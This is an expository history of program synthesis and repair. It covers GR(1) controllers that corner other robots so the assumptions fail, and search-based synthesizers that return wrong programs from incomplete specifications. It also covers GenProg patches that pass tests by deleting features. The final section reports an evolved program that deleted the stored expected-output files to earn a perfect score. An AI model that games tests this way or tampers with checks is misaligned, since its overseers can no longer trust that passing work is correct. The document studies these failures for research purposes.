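This sensible rule can make the problem worse. If the safety rules leave the environment with no legal move, the system wins immediately, so the algorithm finds such positions in its first round. The controller may therefore trap the environment even when a useful route to its goal exists. As with the empty list in the sorting example, the search finds the unwanted solution first because it is easy to reach.

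#### Robots that corner their neighbours

Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. Ehlers and colleagues specified a robot that patrols between two places on a grid of 15 by 8 cells while another robot or a person moves in the same space. The specification assumes that if the robot and the other stand next to each other for a long time, the other eventually moves away. The GR(1) synthesizer slugs produced a controller that in some cases made the robot try to trap the other in a corner, unless the robot was already very close to its goal. Once trapped, the other could not move away, so the assumption failed and the robot no longer had to patrol.

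Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, got a similar result from slugs in a six-cell maze. Two robots each had to visit a pair of corners infinitely often, using the same narrow passage. The synthesizer produced a controller for one robot and could assume that the other would keep visiting its corners. When the other robot left its starting corner, the synthesized robot waited for it to get through the passage, then moved into the empty corner and stayed there for ever. If the other robot hesitated at the start, the synthesized robot parked in the passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues write that slugs and similar tools "regularly" produce controllers that satisfy "the letter of the specification but not its intent".

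These are clear cases of the evil genie failure, and anyone with the tool and the specification can reproduce them. They don't require a careless user. Everything the user wrote about the door or the other robot was true, and the guarantee described exactly what the user wanted. The user left out only what most people would take for granted, that the system should not interfere with the assumptions.

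### Repairs and four goals

The user can repair the doorway specification by weakening the assumption. If the door only has to open infinitely often or find the robot in the doorway infinitely often, a parked robot no longer makes the assumption false:

GF(open ∨ doorway) → GF delivery

The parked robot now violates the specification, while the robot that stands clear still satisfies it. But the user has to notice the problem first. Ehlers and colleagues object that a larger specification can have many such cases and they can be hard to find, so adding an exception for each would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

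GR(1) tools already have a partial defence. They require the system to obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own, even if the environment will later violate another assumption. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues illustrate the effect of this requirement with a system that must grant each request on the next tick. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests, but not to repeat a request before it gets a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment must either stop after one request or repeat it too soon, so it violates one of these assumptions.

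The defence stops this trick because the system breaks its rule on the tick after the first request, before the environment has done anything wrong. If we change "on the next tick" to "eventually", the trick works again, because the system can withhold grants for ever without breaking the rule at any particular tick. The defence doesn't stop the robot in the doorway either, for the same reason: its deliveries are never definitely late.

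Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues used such cases to argue that correctness alone is too weak a standard. They proposed four goals for a synthesized system:

- **Be correct.** Meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy.** Meet the guarantees as well as possible even when an assumption fails.
- **Never give up.** If success against every environment is impossible, still try to succeed against the one you have.
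- **Cooperate.** Help the environment meet the assumptions if you can, or at least allow it to.

Their example of laziness is an air traffic system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, the assumption is false, and the system can stop serving any of them without violating its specification. A sensible system would respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away. It would also keep trying when success can't be guaranteed only because every plane might declare an emergency at once.

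The usual implication meets only the first goal. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues reviewed the alternatives available in 2014 and concluded that none met all four. The following examples show why.

| Approach | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust synthesis | Small failures by the environment lead to only small failures by the system | Plans for the worst case, so it may do less than it could in a friendlier environment |
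| Best-effort strategies | The system keeps trying from positions where it cannot force a win | Still counts a broken assumption as a success |
| Treating the environment as random | Maximizes the chance of success | May fail against an environment that behaves badly |
| Building the system and its environment together | Both meet their requirements | Works only with that particular environment |
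| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Works with any partner that meets its own specification | Requires nothing once the partner fails, and may have no solution |

They did not claim to have an answer. They thought the best solution might depend on the application, and that even if a perfect one existed, it might take too much computation to find.

### Finding bad assumptions in advance

A tool can also warn the user before synthesis by swapping the roles in the game and checking whether the environment can satisfy the assumptions however the system behaves. In the doorway game it cannot, because the robot can park. A specification that allows the system to force the environment to break an assumption is called non-well-separated.

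Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built a tool that detects this and shows the user how the system could do it. It also finds a smallest set of assumptions that together cause the problem. In the doorway game, the set would contain the assumptions that the door keeps opening and that it cannot open while the robot is in the way. Neither causes the problem alone, because if the door could push the robot aside, parking there would not keep it shut, and if the door were not assumed to keep opening, keeping it shut would not violate an assumption.

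Maoz and Ringert tested 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation was a common problem. This is better evidence of how widespread the fault is than the six-cell maze, which Majumdar and colleagues designed to demonstrate it. But it doesn't show how often synthesized controllers break the environment assumptions, since a synthesizer may still return a well-behaved controller when the specification allows one that breaks them. Specifications written for research may also differ from those that industry would write. One large collection of GR(1) specifications, for instance, comes from undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who were building Lego robots and other small systems.

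The check can also be too strict. It requires that the environment be able to satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does, and in many reasonable specifications it cannot. For example, a person sharing a corridor with a robot can usually get past, but not if the robot always moves to block the way. The user then has to rewrite the specification, even though it would work for a robot that did not try to block people. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presented faster checks and a way to synthesize controllers that do not exploit the fault.

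### Controllers that leave the door free

Ehlers and colleagues had already changed the GR(1) algorithm in 2015 to prevent such behaviour. They call a controller cooperative if, at every point in every run, the environment can still meet all its assumptions. The parked robot fails this test because, once it has settled in the doorway for good, the door can no longer open infinitely often.

As with the non-vacuous arbiter, the user cannot add this requirement to an LTL formula, because it concerns what the environment could still do, and the formula's truth depends only on what actually happens. The algorithm has to change instead.

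The new algorithm first forbids any move that would leave the environment without a legal reply. It then adds two conditions to the calculation of winning positions. Every waiting position must have a path to the next goal or to a position closer to it, possibly with the environment's help. Every winning position must also have a path to each event the environment is assumed to bring about.

In the doorway game, both positions pass these tests. A robot standing clear is one move from a delivery if the door opens, and a robot in the doorway is two moves away. But the controller now chooses the move that shortens this path, so a robot in the doorway steps back.

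The extra conditions make synthesis slower. For the grid of 15 by 8 cells, it took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8. For a maze of 32 by 32 cells, with about two million positions in the game, it took 464 seconds instead of 28, almost 17 times as long. Both methods remain singly exponential in the number of bits.

Majumdar and colleagues developed a similar algorithm independently, and learned of the earlier work shortly before they submitted the final version of their paper. They compared their algorithm with the standard one on larger versions of their maze, and the standard one blocked the other robot in every case.

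| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Algorithm that avoids blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 second | 2,144 states, 4 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

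The blocking controllers were much smaller because a robot that parks permanently has few further decisions to make. Majumdar and colleagues also tried letting the other robot move up to two steps at a time and jump over the synthesized one, so that blocking no longer worked. The standard algorithm then needed 3,926 states for the 3 × 20 maze instead of 64. A synthesizer that looks for the smallest controller would therefore tend to choose blocking whenever the specification permits it.

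Even the improved algorithms require only that the environment always has some way to satisfy the assumptions, which may be inconvenient or even impractical. Majumdar and colleagues imagine that the other robot has to return to its starting corner to recharge before going to the opposite corner. If the specification doesn't mention the battery, the synthesized robot may leave the direct route open but block the way back to the charger.

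The requirement also sets no limit on how long the environment may have to wait. Suppose the robot blocks the doorway for 999,999 ticks out of every million, steps aside for one, and makes a delivery if the door opens then. The door can still open infinitely often, and the robot delivers a parcel whenever it opens, so this controller is both correct and cooperative. The algorithm of Ehlers and colleagues favors short paths to the goal, so it would not choose this controller, but their definition of a cooperative controller allows it.

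## 1987–2018: Searching for programs with a constraint solver

Most of the code in a program takes some inputs, returns a result and stops, unlike bus arbiters and robot controllers, which run forever. Deductive synthesizers for such code could build only programs that their rules could derive, and every new subject needed new rules. A synthesizer can instead guess a program, check it against the specification, and guess again if it fails. It needs only a description of the programs it may try and a reliable way to reject the wrong ones.

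*Synthesizing Programs with Constraint Solvers*, a conference tutorial by Bodik and Torlak (2012), explains why one might search for a program instead of deducing it. Deduction needs axioms, which are hard to write for some subjects, such as calculations with sparse matrices (matrices that consist mostly of zeros). It also needs a complete specification, while a search can use a partial one and gives users more control over the form of the program. Bodik and Torlak acknowledge that deduction has the advantage of considering only correct programs, because its rules preserve correctness. Most of the programs that a search considers are wrong, so the correctness of its result depends on how each program is checked.

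### Every possible sequence of instructions

*Superoptimizer*, a 1987 paper by Massalin at Columbia University, described a search that starts with a working machine-language program supplied by the user. The superoptimizer generates every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that computes the same function.

One of Massalin's examples computes the sign of a number, which is −1, 0 or 1. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to different instructions depending on the result. This takes eight instructions, or six with clever coding. The superoptimizer found a sequence of four, with no comparisons or jumps. The number starts in register A and the answer ends up in register B. The carry is a bit the processor uses to record whether the last calculation overflowed.

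| Instruction | Number is −5 | Number is 0 | Number is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double A | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = −1 | B = 0 | B = 0 |
| Subtract A and the carry from zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Double B and add the carry | B = −1 | B = 0 | B = 1 |

The first version of the superoptimizer tried to prove each candidate equivalent to the original by comparing their logical formulas. It could test only about 40 programs per second, which limited it to sequences of three instructions. Massalin then replaced the proof with a quick test on chosen inputs. For the sign function, these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. The superoptimizer could now test 50,000 programs per second, and in several hours it found programs of up to 12 instructions.

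Passing these tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. A sequence that used only the lowest 16 bits of the number would pass all of them and still return 0 for 65,536. Massalin inspected the results by hand, which was practical for programs of about a dozen instructions, and had "yet to find an incorrect program". Cox (2008) notes in *Superoptimizer*, a blog post about this work, that sequences that pass usually match the function but are not guaranteed to.

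### Programs with holes

Programmers often have some idea of what a good program might look like, which Massalin's search did not use. In Sketch, the user writes most of the program and leaves a hole, written ??, wherever the details are hard to work out. The specification is usually a second program that is simple and slow. The synthesizer has to fill the holes so that both programs return the same result for every input.

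*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) described the Sketch language. An earlier system, StreamBit, derived programs with rewrite rules and had proved so hard to use that only one of its authors could write non-trivial sketches for it. With Sketch, the researchers wanted anyone who could write the finished program to be able to write the sketch.

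One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a word of bits and returns a word with a 1 in that position and 0s elsewhere, so 10100111 gives 00001000. The simple program examines the bits one by one. A programmer may remember that there is a faster way, using addition and the bitwise operations NOT and AND, but not which constants it needs:

NOT(x + ??) AND (x + ??)

Sketch fills the first hole with 0 and the second with 1.

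To fill holes, the synthesizer translates the program into a formula and gives it to a constraint solver. Bodik and Torlak explain this with a program that should compute x + x by shifting the bits of x to the left. Shifting by h places multiplies x by 2^h, so the output is

y = x · 2^h

A solver can solve this equation for any of its variables. If we give it x and h, it finds y, just as running the program would. If we give it x = 2 and y = 4, it finds h = 1, which is the missing constant. The choice of input matters, because x = 0 and y = 0 would allow any value of h.

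Sketch uses a SAT solver, which works with variables that are either true or false, so Sketch represents every number as bits. SMT solvers, which other synthesizers use, also understand arithmetic and other operations on data. Both kinds of solver improved greatly in the years before these tools appeared. Sketch completed the most complex part of an efficient program for AES, a standard cipher, in about an hour. In a contest for graduate students, one contestant used Sketch to work out how to transpose a matrix with special processor instructions. Sketch took less than five minutes, while the contestant had earlier spent about half a day solving the same problem by hand.

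### The larger of two numbers

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) gave many of these search problems a common form, known as SyGuS. The user supplies a formula and a grammar, a set of rules for building the expressions the synthesizer may try. A grammar can also express requirements that a formula about inputs and outputs can't, such as a limit of seven multiplications in a program that multiplies two small matrices.

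The usual way to solve such a problem is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, which Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed for Sketch. The synthesizer keeps a collection of inputs, which may start out empty, and repeats these steps:

1. Find a program in the grammar that satisfies the specification on every input in the collection.
2. Ask a solver for any other input on which this program violates the specification.
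3. If there is none, return the program. Otherwise, add the input to the collection and start again.

Suppose the user wants the larger of two non-negative integers. The grammar allows the inputs x and y, addition, and expressions of the form "if a ≥ b then c else d". The specification has three clauses:

f(x, y) ≥ x ∧ f(x, y) ≥ y ∧ (f(x, y) = x ∨ f(x, y) = y)

If the synthesizer tries the smallest expressions first, the search can go like this:

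| Round | Inputs collected | Candidate | Input that refutes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | x | (0, 1) | 0 is less than 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | y | (1, 0) | 0 is less than 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | x + y | (1, 1) | 2 is neither of the inputs |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | if x ≥ y then x else y | None | |

In round 3, the synthesizer uses the solver to find two non-negative integers whose sum is less than one of them or equal to neither. Any two positive integers meet this condition, and the solver returns (1, 1). In round 4, the solver checks the conditional expression in the same way and finds no input that violates the specification. This proves the program correct for all non-negative integers, although the search used only three pairs.

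Alur and colleagues describe almost the same run, with a grammar that also includes the constants 0 and 1. Their synthesizer tried one more candidate, which always returns 1 and failed on the input (0, 0). The synthesizer generated about 200 expressions but sent only five to the solver. It could reject most of the others immediately by testing them on the inputs it had collected. It also saved work by treating two expressions as the same as long as they gave equal results on all those inputs. If it has collected only (0, 1), for instance, x + y and y both give 1, so it needs to keep only one of them.

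A few well-chosen inputs are often enough, because each one eliminates many wrong programs. *Theory*, a page of University of Washington course notes from 2026, gives the example of a sketch of the sign function with 243 possible completions, where two counterexamples are enough to single out the correct one. But in the worst case the number of rounds can grow exponentially, and the search may never end if the grammar allows expressions of any size.

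### A missing clause

Suppose the user forgets the third clause, that the result must be x or y. The first two rounds stay the same. In round 3, the solver looks for two non-negative integers whose sum is less than one of them. There are none, so the synthesizer returns x + y.

The conditional expression also satisfies the shorter specification, but the synthesizer never reaches it because the sum is shorter. The sum has three symbols and the conditional has six, counting the test, the choice between branches and each use of an input as one symbol. The deductive tableau could produce the same wrong program, but only if somebody had given it a suitable axiom about sums. Here the user only has to allow addition, because the solver has arithmetic built in.

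More rounds or a faster solver would make no difference, because x + y never violates the formula.

The effect of the omission depends on which inputs are allowed. If they may be negative, (−1, 0) rules out x + y, because the sum, −1, is less than 0. No other sum of the inputs works either, so the search continues to the conditional and returns the right program from an incomplete specification. The user might never discover the omission, or might do so only after reusing the formula for non-negative numbers. Alur and colleagues' first example relies on the same luck. Their formula requires only that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x for all integers, and they give the larger number as a possible solution.

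*Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar gap. If the formula requires the result to be greater than both inputs, a program can satisfy it by returning the larger input plus 1 or plus 2.

A user can also ask the solver the wrong question about a correct equation. The Washington notes give an example in Rosette, a programming language with a built-in connection to a solver. The user wants a constant c such that c · x = x + x for every x, but enters both c and x as unknowns. This asks only whether the equation can hold for some x, so Rosette returns x = 0 and c = 0, which the notes call "a correct answer to the wrong question". When the user marks x as standing for every integer, Rosette returns c = 2.

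These cases show clearly how the failure arises, but they are teaching examples whose right answers were known in advance. They are weaker evidence of trouble in practice than the controllers that made robots block their neighbours.

### Grammars, sketches and types that supply missing conditions

The user can get the right program from the two-clause specification by removing addition from the grammar. An expression built only from x, y and conditionals always returns either x or y, so the missing clause holds automatically. The user can do this without noticing that the clause is missing, because someone listing the operations needed to find the larger number would probably leave out addition anyway.

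This protection is weaker if the grammar also includes the constant 1, because a program may then return 1 for (0, 0) and the larger number for every other pair. That program satisfies both remaining clauses but needs an extra test, so a search that starts with the smallest programs finds the right one first. Without addition, no program in the grammar satisfies the formula that requires a result greater than both inputs, so the user gets no program instead of an unwanted one.

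Bodik and Torlak recommend a sketch for the same purpose when a complete specification is too hard to write. The user can also add assertions about how the program works, such as a limit on the number of iterations. A suitable limit would exclude the sorting program that tries every arrangement of a list.

In one example from Solar-Lezama's *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (2009), the sketch supplies a condition missing from the specification. The task is to build a barrier that makes several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) wait until all of them have reached the same point. The specification is a test in which each thread, after passing the barrier, checks that its left and right neighbours have arrived. A mechanism that made each thread wait only for its two neighbours would pass this test with any number of threads. But the sketch makes the threads count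 down a shared counter and wait for a shared signal, and gives them no way to check on their neighbours, so the idea of waiting for every thread is already in the sketch.

A specification can also be written as a type. Every value in a typical programming language has a type, such as "integer" or "list of integers". A refinement type adds a logical condition, such as "an integer that is at least x and at least y". Synquid, which Nadia Polikarpova, Ivan Kuraj and Armando Solar-Lezama presented in 2016, takes a refinement type as its specification and searches for a program of that type. It can reject an unfinished program as soon as one of its parts has the wrong type.

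Synquid's types can also be polymorphic, which means that the same program must work for many types of data. Suppose the user asks for a function that takes two values, x and y, of any ordered type and returns a value of that type that is at least as large as both. The function can't add its inputs, because they might be names or dates. It has to return x or y, the only values it has, which makes the two-clause specification complete.

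Sorting benefits less. A function that must sort lists of any ordered type can't return a list of zeros, because it has no way to make a zero. But it can drop elements, repeat them or return the empty list, so the user has to write a condition on the output's contents.

Any of these restrictions can be too tight. Solar-Lezama found that programmers easily forget to include an option that the solution needs, and that an unsolvable sketch can be harder to debug than an ordinary program. This makes the tool harder to use, but it is a different problem from the one Wilson complained about.

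### Checks that stop at small cases

Sketch can translate a program into bits only if the program's input has a maximum size. As Gulwani and colleagues point out, Sketch's guarantee therefore covers only inputs up to that size.

Solar-Lezama's example of reversing a list shows how much a bounded check can miss. The specification is a test harness that builds a list, calls the synthesized code and checks the result. The synthesizer guarantees that the harness will succeed for every list with fewer than N elements. With N = 4, synthesis took less than a minute on a laptop, but the guarantee covered only lists of up to three elements. A program that just swaps the first and last elements reverses all of those correctly, but turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 4, 2, 3, 1. The harness would accept this program, although the synthesizer is unlikely to produce it because the sketch builds a new list inside a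 loop.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues also used Sketch to complete a program for Karatsuba's method of multiplying large numbers, which replaces four smaller multiplications with three. Sketch verified the program only for 12-bit numbers. The researchers state that it is correct for numbers of every size but leave the programmer to verify this.

Word size creates the same kind of gap. Sketch produced a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word by adding groups of bits in parallel. It shifts the bits by 1, 2, 8 and 4 places instead of the textbook's 1, 2, 4 and 8, and works just as well. But its constants are correct only for 16-bit words, so on a 32-bit word it would ignore the upper half. Some synthesizers search with narrow words to save time, then repeat the check at full width before returning a program.

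The usual justification for checking only small inputs is that a program that is correct on all inputs up to some size is also correct on larger ones. Bodik and Torlak call this the small-world hypothesis and add that there are "no formal guarantees". The hypothesis is more plausible for a program that somebody wrote to work at every size. A synthesizer accepts any program that passes on small inputs, and if it favors short programs, it is more likely to return one that omits steps only large inputs require.

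A harness can also exclude difficult inputs without limiting their size. If the harness for a sorting routine fills its lists with distinct numbers, a program that discards repeated elements will pass, even if the harness correctly compares the contents of the input and output. Cordell Green's 1969 specification had the same gap because he considered only lists without repeated numbers. Such an assumption is easier to miss in a harness than in a formula, because it is part of the code that prepares the test rather than a stated condition.

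The Karatsuba and bit-counting programs are both correct for the sizes that Sketch checked, so they show how far its guarantee extends, not a search exploiting a gap. The problem is also easier to fix than a missing clause, because the user can raise the size limit or test the finished program on larger inputs without working out which requirement is missing.

### An existing program as the specification

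Most of these difficulties disappear when the specification is a program that already does the job. Massalin's superoptimizer and most of the Sketch examples started from such a program. It determines the output for every input, including those the user never thought about. If an old sorting routine keeps records with equal keys in their original order, its replacement must do so too, even if nobody wrote that requirement down.

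The synthesizer can also run the existing program on new inputs during the search. *Program Synthesis Explained* (2015), a blog post, describes a method for doing this when the synthesizer can't look inside the existing program. Suppose that program computes √(x + y), and the synthesizer starts with only its results for (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are 0 and 1. Both √x + y and x + y fit. A solver finds an input that separates these two candidates, such as (4, 5), where they give 7 and 9. The existing program gives 3 on this input, so both candidates are wrong. When only one candidate remains, the synthesizer still has to check it, because the right program may need operations that the synthesizer doesn't have.

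A complete specification can still be wrong. *Search-based Program Synthesis* discusses a program that averages two 32-bit numbers. The obvious formula, (x + y)/2, fails when the sum doesn't fit into 32 bits. If x and y are both 3 billion, it gives about 853 million. A slower program that converts the numbers to 64 bits gives the right answer, and a synthesizer can use it as the specification to find an equivalent program that uses only 32-bit operations. But if the user supplied the obvious formula as the specification, the synthesizer would have to reproduce its errors.

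The user also has to decide which results count as output. Massalin's program for the sign of a number overwrites register A, so the original number is lost. This is harmless if nothing needs the number afterwards, but the caller has to know.

Specifications usually leave running time unconstrained as well. In superoptimization this is deliberate, since the purpose is to find an equivalent program that runs faster or uses less space. But timing can also affect security. Even if a cryptographic circuit's outputs reveal nothing about a secret key, the time it takes to produce them may depend on the key. An attacker can then learn something about the key by measuring the delay, and a replacement circuit with identical outputs may be more vulnerable than the original. *Search-based Program Synthesis* describes how researchers used SyGuS to repair circuits against such attacks. They had to include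 timing in the problem, because requiring identical outputs doesn't prevent timing leaks.

### The SyGuS competitions

A common format let researchers compare synthesizers on the same problems, and from 2014 they held a competition every year. The programs were small at first, but the tools improved quickly. In one family of problems, the task was to synthesize a program that returns the largest of n numbers. In 2014, every synthesizer solved it for two numbers, only one solved it for three, and none solved it for four. By 2017, synthesizers could solve it for up to 21. They took less than 5 seconds for n up to 10, but 2,100 seconds for 21, producing an expression of size 1,621. In 2014, no synthesizer could solve another set of problems, taken from a 2013 programming contest. In 2017, the competitors solved all of them, most in less than 10 seconds.

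The winner in 2014 listed expressions from the smallest upwards, much as in the search for the larger of two numbers. EUSolver, which won the general category in 2017, also looked for small expressions that were right on only some of the collected inputs, and tried to join them with tests that chose between them. For the larger of two numbers, x is right on some inputs and y on the rest, and the test x ≤ y separates the two groups. EUSolver could therefore build the conditional without first working through all the smaller expressions.

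This method might even have avoided the mistake caused by the missing clause. After the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), x and y together cover both, so EUSolver could join them into the correct program before it considered x + y. The specification would still be incomplete, and the better result would be a side effect of a technique designed for speed.

Even the best tools were still far from being able to write ordinary software. According to Gulwani and colleagues, the leading superoptimizer in 2017 could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, but finding an expert's version of MD5, a widely used function that computes short fingerprints of files, would have meant exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³. The competition's synthesizers did best when they had to find a single function, with a restricted grammar and a specification that allowed only one input–output behaviour. The organizers compared them by the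 number of problems solved, the time taken and the size of the resulting expressions. With the clause missing from the specification, x + y would have counted as a solution and would have scored better on size than the program the user wanted.

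## 2009–2020: Tests and examples in place of a full specification

Every SyGuS problem starts from a formula, but few existing programs come with one. When Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues set out to repair ten faulty C programs in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), they found no formal specification for any of them. Smith, Barr and colleagues made a rough count for Python in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They found that in March 2014, only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in Debian, a large collection of free software, depended on the most popular Python library for writing preconditions and postconditions. Most programs do have some tests, though, and almost anyone can give an example of what a program should do, so many researchers worked from tests and examples instead of complete formulas.

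A set of tests is also a specification, and we can write it as a formula. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, do this for three tests of a program that should return the larger of two numbers:

(x = 0 ∧ y = 0 → f(x, y) = 0) ∧ (x = 1 ∧ y = 0 → f(x, y) = 1) ∧ (x = 4 ∧ y = 3 → f(x, y) = 4)

For any other pair of numbers, all three parts are true whatever f returns. A program that always returns x passes all three tests. Computer scientists call this overfitting, meaning that the program passes the given tests without doing the general task. A user who writes a formula may forget a condition, but tests leave the output unspecified for almost every input from the start, so the user has to rely on the synthesizer to generalize sensibly.

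### GenProg

Weimer and colleagues' repair tool, GenProg, is the one that made a buggy sorting program always return an empty list. GenProg takes a faulty program, some tests it passes and at least one it fails, and searches for a small change that makes the program pass them all. Their first example is a short program that prints the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the first number is 0, the program prints the right answer and then loops forever, so it fails the test with inputs 0 and 55.

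A program that just prints its second number and stops would pass this test. But given 1071 and 1029 it would print 1029, when the right answer is 21. The user can exclude it by including that pair among the tests. GenProg then searches as follows:

1. Run the tests and record which statements each one executes. Statements that only the failing test reaches are the main candidates for change.
2. Create a population of 40 variants of the program. Each change deletes a statement, swaps it with another, or inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program.
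3. Compile and test every variant. A variant scores 1 point for each test that the original program passed and 10 for the test that it failed.
4. Choose variants at random, favouring high scores, and mix parts of each with the original program. Make further random changes and test again, for up to ten generations.
5. When a variant passes every test, remove any changes it doesn't need.

GenProg inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the program, because Weimer and colleagues assumed that a program missing a check in one place often has a similar check somewhere else. The greatest common divisor program already contained a command to stop, and GenProg repaired the program by copying that command to just after the line that prints the answer.

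GenProg repaired all ten programs, which had 63,000 lines in total, and a successful search took about three minutes on average. Some repairs removed useful features. To fix a C code formatter that could get stuck in a loop while reading comments, GenProg removed the formatter's handling of ordinary C comments. In a Tetris game with a security hole, it removed the code that located the player's preferences file, so every player got the default settings.

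Weimer and colleagues also tested this effect deliberately on a web server with a security hole. With six tests, GenProg closed the hole and kept all the relevant features. When they left out the test for POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server, GenProg produced a repair that disabled those requests. They wrote that their technique "aggressively prunes functionality" unless a test covers it, and they considered this acceptable for a quick fix. A programmer who reads a four-line change also has a fair chance of noticing what it removes.

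Later versions of GenProg stored each variant as a list of edits instead of a full copy of the program's syntax tree. *ARJA* (2017), a paper on repairing Java programs, credits this change with solving GenProg's problems of scale. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code, according to *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), SIGEVO's notice of a prize for the work.

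### Patches that pass and patches that are right

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these results, along with those of two related tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They checked whether each patch gave the right output on the tests used to find it, and whether it repaired the bug.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
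|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Gave the right output on every test | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, equivalent to a single deletion or early exit | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

The 304 GenProg patches that gave wrong output had passed because of faults in how the tests were run. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. The developers of PHP, a programming language, had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's test system ran that script on the newly patched copy of PHP. If the patch made PHP crash, the script crashed too, and the test system counted the crash as a success.

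But only 5 of the 110 patches that did give the right output were correct. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature and no other test depended on that feature, so deleting it was enough to pass. One patch for libtiff removed a faulty safety check, which brought back a security hole that let attackers run code remotely. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

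Qi and colleagues examined every GenProg patch from the 2012 study, so their results are much stronger evidence of the evil genie failure than a collection of striking examples would be. Two of the researchers had a stake in the outcome because they were developing a competing repair tool, Prophet. But the team supplied a test that exposes the fault in each wrong patch, so others can check their verdicts.

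Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that excluded the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to exclude these, GenProg found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could not make the changes needed to fix most of the bugs. Another repair project's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those were also in GenProg's search space. Even with a perfect specification, GenProg would have repaired very few of these bugs, so taking the tests literally was not its only limitation.

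Qi and colleagues also built a tool called Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, makes a function return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. For 27 of the 105 bugs, Kali found a patch that passed the tests, and for 3 it found a correct patch, so it did at least as well as the three more elaborate tools. They didn't recommend Kali for repairing programs, but suggested that its patches could help a programmer locate a bug, because the code it removes is often the code that needs changing.

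### Testing patches with a second set of tests

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting with a method from machine learning, in which researchers train a system on one set of data and evaluate it on another. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six assignments in a first-year C course at the University of California, Davis. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, from a model solution. A repair tool used one set to find a patch, and the researchers then ran the patched program on the other set.

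GenProg found a patch for about 60% of the programs it tried to repair using all or part of the instructor's tests. The median patch passed only 75% of a second set of tests. More thorough tests gave better patches, but if a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break something than to improve the program.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the second was the smallest. Given the six generated tests, GenProg produced a patch that included a rule to return the third number if the second was less than the first and no earlier rule applied. Only one of the tests had a second number less than the first. Its inputs were 2, 0 and 1, and the third number happened to be the right answer.

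| Inputs | Median | Student's program | Patched program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | No answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | No answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patch made the program pass all six generated tests, but the program then passed only five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six. Another GenProg run with a different random starting point produced a much better patch, which returned the third number only after ruling out the other two. Both patches passed the same six tests, so which one the user got depended on chance.

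Smith and colleagues tried two ways to reduce overfitting. Removing unnecessary changes from a patch made no difference. Generating several patches for one program and using their most common answer helped a little when the patches were poor, but not when they were good. The students' final programs also overfitted, failing some of the generated tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. This comparison makes the tools look better than they are, because the students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines.

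Methods other than random search also have this problem. Le, Thung and colleagues reported in 2018 that repair tools based on logical analysis of the program overfit in various ways.

### Programs that interfere with the test

A program can also get a perfect score by altering the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes GenProg's empty list and also an experiment in which researchers scored evolving programs by comparing their output with correct output stored in files. One program deleted those files, and the scoring system gave its output a perfect score because there was nothing left to compare it with.

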